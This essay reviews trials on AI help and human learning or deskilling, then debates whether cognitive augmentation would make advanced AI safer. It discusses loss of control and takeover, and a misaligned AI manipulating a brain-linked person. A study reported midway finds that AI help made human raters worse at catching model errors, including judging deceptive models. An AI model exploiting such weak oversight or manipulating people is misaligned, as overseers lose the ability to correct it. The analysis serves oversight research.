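Other trials have found that AI helps people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which worked solutions written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17 per cent, compared with under 2 per cent for no help. Gains from help written by human tutors did not differ significantly from gains from ChatGPT's. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a harder test than a comparison with no help, in which students with an AI tutor learned more, and in less time, than students in an active-learning class. The designers had made sure that the students completed the reasoning steps themselves.

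*AI Cosmos* (2026) compares three designs in a preregistered trial with 54 learners. One group had an unrestricted chatbot, another had a model that would not supply complete solutions, and the third had the same restricted model plus a workbench for writing, running and debugging code. The third group learned the most, among both weak and strong starters. This result is tentative because each group had fewer than twenty people.

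Even an assistant without guardrails can improve how people later perform without it. Fan describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised 211 people's unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mostly asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

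Whether users do the reasoning themselves seems to matter more than whether they use AI. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers. Those users solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern in screen recordings of their programmers. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent on the quiz, while four who pasted in the AI's code averaged 39 per cent. Another four, who kept asking the AI to find and fix their errors, were the slowest group and scored 24 per cent.

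However, these people chose how to use the AI, and good learners may choose differently from bad ones. In Liu and colleagues' own data, participants who had the AI and ignored it solved 89 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for the control group. Neither group used AI, so AI cannot explain the difference. The people who ignored it were probably keener or more able to begin with, although their pretest scores did not show it.

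Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the score penalty for getting help to try to change how often people asked for it. Their 124 participants arranged six objects according to logical rules, and some could give up part of their score to have a simulated assistant reveal where one object went. Those with a smaller penalty asked about twice as often. Later, without help, they took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had the assistant, though they were just as accurate. All the groups improved with practice, the low-penalty group least, but the evidence for that difference is weak by the usual statistical standard.

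Wu and colleagues also recorded how long participants worked alone before asking for help, and found that those who worked alone longer improved more. After controlling for this time, the number of requests made no difference. This suggests that asking for help does little harm if the person has tried first, but the researchers did not assign people to try first. Fan finds the same gap across the whole literature, where experimenters have randomised which tool people get but never how much of the thinking they do themselves.

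### Doctors who already had the skill

Pupils and new programmers fail to acquire a skill, which medical educators call never-skilling. Losing an existing skill would be a different harm, and the best-known evidence for it comes from colonoscopy. Software can mark suspicious growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that may become cancer.

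*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI software, and in 22.4 per cent of those they performed without it in the three months afterwards. The study covered 1,443 examinations, and the plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could account for some of the fall.

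A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent of examinations before using AI, 39.5 per cent while using it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. The experienced doctors' rate stayed between 26.7 and 28.3 per cent throughout. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. Six of the doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

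Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when their unaided performance dropped, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once the software is gone. That is a reasonable guess, but hospitals don't usually remove such software once they adopt it, so the Polish conditions are closer to ordinary practice. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest loss, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

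For trainees, there is even some evidence of a benefit. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with the software did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

### Knowing when the AI is wrong

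Someone might keep all their skills and still use AI badly, by ignoring it when it is right or following it when it is wrong. Sánchez describes trials of both. In one, fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, those without it scored 74, and the model alone scored 92.

In the other experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 per cent to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The experimenters made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real system would, so the results show that doctors can be misled but not how often this happens. Training may not be enough to prevent it. Among 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI,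 those who then received faulty advice still reasoned worse than those who received sound advice.

The same problem arises when people supervise AI. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. They were looking for complementarity, meaning that people and AI make different mistakes and so a combination of the two could beat either alone.

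Combining human and AI answers could have beaten either alone. Groups of three raters working without AI got 62.5 per cent of the questions right, and Anthropic's model Sonnet got 65.3 per cent. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of the questions, so a referee who always knew which answer to pick would have scored 78 per cent (65.3 + 12.7).

Shi and colleagues then gave raters AI help in two forms. In one, the AI offered three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, it split the question into smaller parts, answered the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 per cent with the candidate answers and 64.5 per cent with the split questions. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7 per cent to 20.6 per cent with the candidate answers. With the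 split questions, it fell similarly on questions that Google's Gemini got wrong. Assisted raters improved on questions the models got right, so the help in effect moved their answers closer to the AI's.

A supervisor is useful mainly when the AI is wrong, so this is a bad trade-off. With the candidate answers, the share of questions on which people could correct Sonnet falls from 12.7 per cent to about 7 per cent, and even a perfect referee choosing between the human's answer and the model's would score only about 72 per cent. Real referees did much worse. Across 260 set-ups, even with the best rule for each, the average score was 0.3 points below that from simply using whichever source was better overall.

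The trouble was partly that the help left people little to do. On one set of questions, the AI had already filled in 96 per cent of the smaller parts. On another, when the AI's top answer was wrong and one of the other candidates was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time. The comparison between assisted and unassisted raters is observational, so it does not prove that the help caused the change. The raters were also crowdworkers, and specialists might have resisted the AI's influence better.

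People are poor judges of what AI does for them. *Cognitive Debt*, a critical review, cites a trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed they had been 20 per cent faster. It also cites research in which AI users overestimated their own performance, and those who knew most about AI were the most overconfident. Testimonials therefore need to be treated with care. In *Learning is Augmentation*, Chandar recalls learning in one week with an AI what would usually have taken months. This may well be true, since Chandar questioned the model on every detail, as the people who learn most seem to do, but the feeling of having learned a lot is not a test of how much one has learned.

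### Turning a substitute into an aid

*A Beautiful Mind* (Koon, 2025) proposes six design principles for tools that support human reasoning but does not test them in an experiment.

- **Ergonomic.** The tool should suit people as they are, with a small working memory, a mixture of intuition and analysis, and a fear of regretting their decisions.
- **Pre-conclusive.** It should offer evidence and trade-offs and leave the conclusion to the user. Koon contrasts this with "recommend and defend", where the AI gives a verdict and then justifies it.
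- **Directable.** The user decides where, when and how the AI contributes.
- **Exploratory.** The user can try out hypotheses and see what would change if the facts were different.
- **Enhancing.** The tool prompts people to reason better, for instance by looking for fallacies in an article they are reading.
- **Integrated.** Person and AI work on the same task, back and forth, and each can improve the other's work.

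The pre-conclusive principle has the most evidence. Bastani and colleagues' tutor, which gave hints, avoided most of the harm that the plain chatbot did. Shi and colleagues point to earlier work in which people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw its evidence without its verdict. They also suggest making people record their own judgement before they see any advice. This would preserve an independent opinion to check the AI's against and make everyone do some of the thinking.

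Making people think harder does not always work, though. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that users hand over less of their thinking to an AI when feedback gets them to reflect on it. Yet in a term-long trial of 329 students that Fan describes, students who received only reflective prompts often did nothing with them, possibly because beginners don't know enough to answer them. Telling students directly what to fix roughly tripled the odds that they revised their work, and combining the two approaches worked best. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic conversation, doing all the talking themselves while an AI assessed and coached them, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation.

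Koon's principles can also conflict. A directable tool lets its user demand the answer, and most of Liu and colleagues' participants wanted the answer. GPT Tutor protected pupils by refusing to give it. Refusing makes sense for someone learning fractions but would hinder an accountant who needs a total quickly, and the tool may be unable to distinguish between them. Users may also prefer a product that never refuses, which gives companies a commercial reason to offer one.

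### How much harm, to whom, and for how long

Some of the most alarming evidence that AI tools weaken thinking is also the weakest. Gerlich surveyed 666 people and found that those who handed more mental work to tools tended to score lower on critical thinking (a correlation of −0.75), and that heavier AI users handed over more. Because the survey took place at a single point in time, it cannot show which came first, and people who dislike hard thinking may be quicker to use AI. Age and education could also explain part of the pattern, since younger people in the sample relied on AI more and scored lower, and education appeared to be protective. A brain-recording study of 54 people found weaker connectivity in those who wrote essays with ChatGPT, and some of it persisted when they went back to writing alone. But the study was small, and weaker connectivity while writing an essay is not the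 same as a loss of ability.

The randomised trials are much better evidence, but most tested people within minutes or days. In the longest follow-up Fan cites, students took a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way. This is a lasting gap in their knowledge of one subject, but none of these trials shows that people became worse at reasoning in general.

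No one can say how AI tools are affecting the thinking of the population as a whole. The best evidence comes from 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, which Fan also describes. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve, and their results rose in unsupervised tests but fell in supervised ones. We would expect this if students were having ChatGPT do their homework, but other things also changed in those years.

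Most of these experiments tested older models in chat windows. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more, because users no longer have to work out what to ask. A better model may not help by itself. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT, though it compared only early ones.

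The claim of harm is therefore strongest for students and other beginners who use a tool that gives them answers. They probably learn less of the material, and the loss can last for weeks. For experienced professionals the evidence is mixed, and any decline may be reversible. Developers could have avoided much of the harm to beginners, since the pupils in Turkey who did badly used the same model as those who did not, but with different instructions.

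## Would smarter people make advanced AI safer?

Advocates of funding cognitive augmentation usually argue that smarter people would make advanced AI less dangerous, which is a bigger reason than repairing the harm that chatbots do to learners. Some think that people with enhanced brains, or brains linked to computers, could keep pace with AI. Others expect AI to surpass any human, but think that smarter people could first work out how to align or govern it. People often conflate these arguments, although an objection that defeats one may not affect the other.

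### Keeping pace with AI

Elon Musk has long explained Neuralink as a way for people to keep pace with AI. Verdict quotes him as saying that people will be left behind "even in a benign AI scenario", but that a fast enough brain interface would let them "go along for the ride". His concern is the speed of communication, and according to Dezeen, he puts human speech and typing at about 10 bits per second and computers at a trillion. He has also predicted that AI would get "bored" waiting for people to communicate (Ma, 2024, *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*). Musk would start by treating damaged neurons and would consider augmenting healthy people only after thousands of patients had used implants for years.

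Musk sometimes promises safety as well. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports his view that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, and Dezeen quotes him as saying that a fast interface "maybe solves the control problem". But bandwidth alone can't solve that problem, because if an AI had aims its makers never wanted, a faster connection to someone's brain wouldn't change those aims and might make that person easier to manipulate.

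Sam Altman made a different argument in *The Merge* (2017). He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". He used "merge" loosely, to cover anything from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot. But joining two parties ends a conflict only if they then want the same things. Getting AI to want what people want is the alignment problem, so that problem would have to be solved before a merge could help.

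Altman has since changed his tone. The Nation (2026) quotes him as wanting tools that "augment and elevate people" instead of replacing them. OpenAI explained its investment in Merge Labs by saying that brain interfaces would give everyone a natural way to interact with AI, which is a reason to expect a good product but has little to do with safety.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, makes the most careful version of the argument. In November 2025 he asked the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel to imagine that everyone has an obedient AI that earns money for its owner, argues for the owner's interests in politics and sends back a short report. The owner approves the report but no longer takes part in anything, which Sutskever calls a precarious position. His solution, which he says he doesn't like, is for people to become part-AI through "some kind of Neuralink++",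 so that they understand whatever the AI understands. He had already raised the idea in *Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, as a possible response to the changes that would follow once people had solved alignment and stopped misusing AI. His argument therefore assumes that AI is safe and concerns what place people would have afterwards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that enhanced humans could keep up with AI. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare such humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but engineers would build the car first. They argue that even if a brain-computer interface could speed up understanding as well as reading, and let someone run ten computers by thought, an AI could run a million computers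 thousands of times faster. They add that early progress in decoding how the brain stores knowledge might give AI researchers useful ideas before anyone had a working interface.

This argument is convincing as long as AI development continues without restraint. If governments capped the power of AI systems, as Sutskever would like, people might eventually match them, but most of the safety would then come from the cap.

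### Solving alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless want to make people smarter, because they think smarter people could solve alignment. In another part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that the problem looks solvable, but that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems right. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who felt they were making progress towards turning lead into gold. Experiments normally expose such mistakes and somebody tries again, but a mistake with superintelligence might leave nobody alive to do so.

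Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want augmentation to improve people's judgement more than their speed. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. Einstein developed general relativity from sparse evidence, long before satellites made its effects on clocks easy to see. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that someone can get a theory right without a long series of failures.

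Yudkowsky and Soares prefer enhanced humans to AIs as researchers because humans come "pre-aligned", in that very clever people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. An enhanced researcher would need to be clever enough to design a safe superintelligence but would not have to become one. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a group of enhanced researchers might try to seize power. They think this problem is manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic from the start, become smarter slowly and work in a well-designed institution.

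This argument's weak point is its assumption that higher intelligence brings better judgement. Isaac Newton, one of the cleverest people who ever lived, spent decades on alchemy. Einstein shows that a genius can be right before there is enough evidence, but we remember him because he was right, and have mostly forgotten the brilliant people who were equally confident and wrong. If overconfidence is the main danger, stricter outside review might reduce it sooner than augmentation would, and at much lower cost.

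### A presumption in favour of more intelligence

*HIA and X-risk part 1*, by TsviBT, makes the fullest case that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would reduce AI risk. It begins by arguing that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence happened to be the safest. Making people more intelligent would therefore probably reduce the risk. TsviBT adds that this is "not actually a proof of course".

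The argument adapts a test that the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) devised in *The Reversal Test* to expose status quo bias. The test is to ask people who think it would be bad to raise some quantity, such as average intelligence, whether lowering it would be bad too. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction makes things worse. Most points on a curve are not local optima, so Bostrom and Ord think that people who claim this owe an explanation. If they have none, they may just prefer what they are used to.

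Bostrom and Ord discuss four possible explanations:

- Evolution may already have found the best level. They reply that evolution favoured reproduction in a very different environment, and did not aim at human welfare.
- The change may cost too much. They reply that society would pay the costs of adjusting once, while the benefits would be permanent.
- The change may be too risky. They reply that greater intelligence would also help people deal with pandemics and other threats.
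- We may have no duty to create cleverer people instead of helping those who exist. They reply that existing people would also benefit from enhancement, or from having a more capable younger generation.

To deal with the burdens of change, they add a thought experiment in which a poison gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, and everyone takes a gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to make up for it. Years later, the poison begins to disappear. If nobody acts, people will become cleverer than before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would put more poison in the water to prevent this. The result would be the same as if people had taken the therapy without any poisoning, so it is hard to welcome it in one case and object to it in the other.

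The test is useful, but it isn't enough to support TsviBT's argument, because it only challenges people who think a decrease in intelligence would be bad. Someone worried about AI could answer that a less intelligent humanity might never have built it, or might have taken another century. This is more plausible about the past than about today, since the chips and methods now exist and less intelligent people would still have to manage them. But it isn't obviously wrong, and anyone who gives this answer passes the test without claiming that the present level of intelligence is ideal.

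The test is also less conclusive for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord note. Even if risk would fall when everyone gains five IQ points, it might not fall when thousands of people gain fifty. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test applies in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that the burden of proof it imposes can be met in a way they missed.

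TsviBT later offered another answer to the test in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which collects reasons why augmentation might be harmful. It suggests that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are now, so a rapid change could weaken society's ability to control dangerous technology. This would normally be a one-off problem of adjustment, and Bostrom and Ord think permanent benefits would outweigh such problems. But if control failed while someone was building superintelligence, there might be nobody left to benefit.

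The reversal test therefore supports, at most, a presumption that somewhat smarter people would be a good thing. It can't show how much safer they would make us, or whether producing them is a good use of money.

### Why safety might need more intelligence than disaster

TsviBT next argues that good outcomes take more understanding to achieve than harmful ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon who wants to help must know where to cut, how deep to go and what to do afterwards. Making a pile of nuclear fuel melt down is easier than drawing steady power from it. In the same way, TsviBT thinks, building an AI that benefits humanity takes more understanding than building one that causes havoc. If so, extra intelligence should help people achieve good outcomes more than it helps them cause harm.

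Some important problems also allow only one attempt. Developers can learn from the failures of weak systems, but on TsviBT's view the first superintelligence has to be safe, because a failure would kill everyone. Trial and error can't solve a problem like that, so people have to understand it in advance, which greater intelligence is supposed to help them do.

The strength of this argument depends on how much people can learn from weaker systems. If failures in today's models resemble those of a superintelligence, researchers can make their mistakes while they can still recover from them, and patient engineering may be enough. Theory matters much more if dangerous behaviour appears only in systems that are already too powerful to stop. TsviBT and Yudkowsky expect the second case, and most of their argument for geniuses depends on it.

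TsviBT also thinks abundance would weaken the motive for building risky AI. Developers promise cures, scientific discoveries and cheap goods. If millions of human geniuses were already providing these, the public would have less reason to accept a gamble with AI. A richer society could spend more on monitoring research and negotiating treaties, and people with more security might care more about the long term. TsviBT suggests that unhappy gifted children are more likely to grow up to work on dangerous AI, but calls this and some of the other ideas speculative.

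Abundance could just as easily speed up the development of superintelligence as slow it down. A richer society has more money to invest in data centres, and companies that want to beat their rivals to superintelligence would still want to if someone else had cured cancer. Abundance is most likely to slow development by changing public opinion, since promises of cures would be a weaker excuse for building superintelligence.

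Finally, TsviBT hopes that smarter AI researchers would see the danger and stop. They would find it easier to imagine what a powerful AI might do, much as someone who understands how viruses spread recoils from a used needle. And if many people who were clearly cleverer than today's researchers said that AI was too dangerous to build, those researchers would find it harder to dismiss the warning as ignorance. Altman's essay gives a reason to doubt this. He foresaw a conflict between two species for dominance of the planet, concluded that the process "probably cannot be stopped", and continued the AI work he was already doing. People can understand a danger and still believe that somebody else will continue if they stop.

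### What else would smarter people speed up?

Both of TsviBT's essays apply a version of differential technological development, the policy of slowing down dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the example of delaying advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology while investing in AI safety and biosafety, and warns that the necessary coordination may be difficult. By this standard, augmentation has to speed up safety research more than it speeds up dangerous technologies.

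A made-up example shows how demanding this can be. Suppose that at present speeds, governments will agree on an effective ban in 15 years, before developers build superintelligence in 20 and researchers solve alignment in 30. Now suppose that augmentation doubles the speed of both kinds of research but doesn't speed up diplomacy. Developers then build superintelligence in 10 years, before either the ban or the solution to alignment, which both take 15. For alignment to come first without a ban, augmentation would have to speed up alignment research more than 1.5 times as much as it speeds up AI development (30 ÷ 20 = 1.5).

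TsviBT gives several reasons to expect smarter people to speed up the wrong things. They would most help "Blue" research, TsviBT's term for exploratory work on new kinds of AI, because new ideas are scarcer there than in "Red" research, which scales up proven methods in large data centres. Blue research is also harder to regulate, because people can do much of it on ordinary computers. Red research would gain less directly, but it has the money and prestige to recruit talented people, and it might go faster still if its leaders feared that enhanced people would replace or stop them.

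Extra talent might also help alignment research less than capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can run an experiment, see whether it worked and combine the result with other people's methods, and many of them can do this at once. In alignment, according to TsviBT, the most important problems may not appear in existing systems, and much of the progress consists of learning why an approach cannot work. Each researcher must absorb those lessons before contributing, so adding people helps less. The work also requires patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, which may have little to do with IQ.

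TsviBT suggests that alignment benefits mainly from extremely intelligent people, while capabilities research also benefits from large numbers of fairly intelligent ones. If so, giving many people a few extra IQ points, which is about what embryo selection offers now, could increase the danger from AI more than it improves safety. The case for augmentation as a protection against AI would then depend on methods that produce much larger gains, which have the least evidence.

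Regulation may benefit least from smarter people. Campaigners already know how to explain the danger, but explaining it to enough people takes time. Politicians have to think it over, deal with competing priorities and negotiate with other countries. Most of the people involved are already alive and would not become smarter themselves. AI companies' lobbyists might benefit more from augmentation than their opponents would. TsviBT also suspects that control could fail suddenly, as with tax evasion, once people become better at evading the rules than others are at enforcing them.

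TsviBT doesn't believe all these objections, but says that some "give me some real pause". TsviBT had already replied to such objections in the first essay, arguing that if society steers its cleverest people towards dangerous work, that is itself a hard problem, and solving it will need more intelligence. But this reply can turn any objection into a reason for augmentation. The extra intelligence would first appear in the society that has the problem, so people would have to fix that society before the intelligence made things worse.

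A commenter on the second essay estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, a figure later revised down, and that almost none of them are trying to reduce existential risk from AI. The commenter concluded that intelligence adds little to "strategic competence", which roughly means knowing which problems matter and acting on them. TsviBT replied that this was probably the most important open question, but still expected augmentation to be very valuable.

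The commenter's figure doesn't settle the question, because almost nobody of average intelligence works on AI risk either. A more useful figure would be the number of exceptionally able people who go into alignment for each one who goes into AI capabilities. TsviBT believes that far more people do exploratory capabilities research than alignment research, which suggests that this ratio is low. Augmentation would probably reproduce that ratio unless something else changed which field talented people choose.

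### Could enhanced people themselves be dangerous?

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), the bioethicists Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu start from a premise that TsviBT shares but reach a much gloomier conclusion. They argue that it is easier to do great harm than equal good. Most drivers could kill several people by driving into a crowd on any day, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Life is like a house of cards, which can fall when a single card is removed.

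Persson and Savulescu also argue that scientific progress gives more and more people the means to kill millions, and that in a large population some will want to. The worst case is what they call "Ultimate Harm", an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. Cognitive enhancement would speed up scientific progress, so they consider it in one respect a change for the worse until people also have effective moral enhancement. By this they mean strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, if necessary by biological means.

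Whether "harm is easier" counts for or against augmentation depends on how clever someone must be to cause a catastrophe. If only a few experts can make a lethal virus, making everyone cleverer adds to the number who can. If people of ordinary ability can already cause a catastrophe, extra intelligence adds little to the threat and may do a lot for defence. In the first essay, TsviBT assumes that dangerous AI is in this second group and takes only persistence to build. But TsviBT's worry about Blue research in the second essay assumes that building it still takes new ideas. These assumptions conflict, so no one who uses the argument can rely on both.

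Persson and Savulescu focus on wicked people, though they accept that incompetence and negligence are dangerous too. Most fears about AI concern well-meaning developers who make mistakes, and greater intelligence should reduce at least the incompetence. The warning is therefore weaker for AI accidents than for biological weapons. It applies more directly to people who would use AI to seize power, and to the situation TsviBT compares to a three-year-old suddenly getting an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

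The philosopher John Harris rejects Persson and Savulescu's premise. His *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) gives the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who tackled a bomber on a plane carrying 290 people and probably saved them all within minutes. Persson and Savulescu answer that Schuringa could save those people only because someone else was threatening them, and that such chances are rare. They are right, but Harris also has a better argument. He says clear thinking is a large part of moral improvement, because prejudices such as racism rest partly on false beliefs that education and reasoning can correct. He also accuses Persson and Savulescu of wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They deny this because they want science to find methods of moral enhancement quickly, and cognitive enhancement might help.

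Fenton made much the same point in *The perils of failing to enhance*, arguing that faster science could make moral enhancement possible. Gordon and Ragonese (2022) proposed a policy based on this idea in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. Regulators would first offer cognitive enhancement only to scientists working on moral enhancement. Once those scientists had developed a safe and effective moral enhancement, other people could have cognitive enhancement too, provided they accepted moral enhancement first.

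A similar plan for AI would give new drugs, implants or thinking tools to alignment researchers before anyone else. That would favour safety, which general access wouldn't do. But it can't work for TsviBT's preferred methods, because nobody can tell which embryo will grow up to be an alignment researcher. TsviBT also thinks restricting access to people of good character would be largely impossible and ethically fraught, and so assumes augmentation would be open to everyone. Controlled access is therefore most practical for the smaller improvements that adults could use at work.

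### Does safety work get better with more time?

Yudkowsky and Soares's plan requires governments to stop the AI race, which would give enhanced researchers years or decades to work on alignment. It would then matter much less that clever people might also be good at building AI, since the law would forbid it. TsviBT's worry about exploratory research on ordinary computers would remain.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models rules that slow down AI development, and finds that their value depends on how productive safety research is. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the model's main estimate, a ceiling on risk raises the chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points. Development then has to slow down so much that the total risk rises, because the lower monthly risk lasts for many more months. The size and even the direction of the effect depend on the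 choice of risk model, so the exact figure means little. But the mechanism makes sense, and it gives advocates of augmentation a good argument. If smarter researchers made safety work more productive, they would also make a pause more worthwhile.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of science funding, distinguishes more science, which brings a dangerous period forward, from better science, which may lower the risk in each year of it. Augmentation could do both. A 2 per cent annual risk of catastrophe adds up to about 33 per cent over 20 years, and halving the annual risk would reduce the total to about 18 per cent. That reduction would be well worth having even if the dangerous period came sooner. But to the author's surprise, the effect of better science on risk was probably too small to matter in that analysis, so augmentation would have to improve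 judgement about danger much more than a typical reform of science does.

### Would the money do more elsewhere?

Even if augmentation would make AI safer, a developer could spend the same money on safety directly. In a reply below TsviBT's second essay, someone who appears to be TsviBT guesses that $200 million to $1 billion might produce strong reproductive methods within five to ten years, not counting the time children would need to grow up. If we assume for easy arithmetic that an alignment researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing, that money would pay for 400 to 2,000 researcher-years of work, which could start almost at once.

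Hiring more researchers of ordinary ability would be better than trying to produce smarter ones if alignment has progressed slowly because the field is young and has too few people. But if progress requires a kind of insight that no living person has, the extra researchers might only write more plausible papers without solving the problem. Nobody knows which is true. A developer can learn something by hiring more people and seeing whether progress speeds up, whereas funding cognitive augmentation would give no answer for decades.

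The other alternative is to have AI do the research. In its 2025 approach to AI safety, Google DeepMind expects AI systems to do most of the work. These systems can run many experiments at once, and developers already own them. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve problems that the best humans cannot would already be dangerous. They also see no way to check whether its solution is safe, or to train it for the task, because nobody has a set of correct answers. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but not whether the theorem captures what people want from a superintelligence.

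Their objection is strongest if AI has to solve the whole problem in one go. Developers can instead use weaker systems for experiments whose results people can verify, then use those results to help check slightly stronger systems. This could fail once people stop noticing the systems' mistakes. With the AI's help, Shi and colleagues' raters became worse at answering the questions it got wrong, so this may happen earlier than developers expect.

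AI could make cognitive augmentation either less or more valuable. AI can do the work of researchers who write code and run experiments, so making those researchers slightly smarter would soon be worth little. But people who can tell good safety research from bad would become more valuable as AI produces more of it for them to judge. Better human judgement would stay valuable until AI could reliably judge its own work, and someone would have to confirm that it could.

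For strong augmentation to be a better use of safety money than these alternatives, all of the following would have to be true:

- Alignment needs rarer insight than today's researchers have, and more people, computing power or ordinary effort would not make up for it.
- AI cannot supply that insight in a form that people can check.
- Enhanced people would improve safety by more than they speed up dangerous research, and by enough to change which comes first.
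- They would arrive in time, which for the genetic methods almost certainly requires a long halt to AI development.
- An extra dollar would do more for augmentation, which has little funding, than for a safety field that could also use it.

Yudkowsky and Soares clearly accept the first two and insist on the halt. TsviBT expects the third to hold, despite having written the best case against it. A developer that plans to have AI do its safety research has rejected the second, at least as a working assumption, so it has little reason of its own to fund cognitive augmentation.

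Better tools for the people who check AI's work have to meet far fewer of these conditions. The tools could be ready within a few years, and a developer could give them to its safety staff first and test whether they work by planting errors. Capabilities researchers could also use them, so they would carry some risk. But they would help in the plan that Google DeepMind describes, and a developer could pay for them from its existing safety budget.

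## Could augmentation arrive in time to matter?

Enhanced researchers can make AI safer only if they start work before the decisive moment when AI's builders either keep it under control or lose control for good. A child born from a selected embryo needs about twenty years to become a researcher, while AI systems improve noticeably within months. Money can shorten the research that comes before the birth, but not the childhood.

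METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow nearly sixfold during a pregnancy. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

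### How soon forecasters expect it

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the slowest of the recent forecasts. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel about AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If so, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median date among superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, was 2047.

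The experts' figures, roughly combined, imply a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. A child born in 2028 would turn twenty in 2048, so on this forecast would probably grow up first. But the forecast may already be out of date. The experts expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 per cent success, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

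The newest forecast's timeline is far shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that in 2027 a company will probably be able to replace all its human AI researchers with AI and outperform the best human team working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both predictions assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

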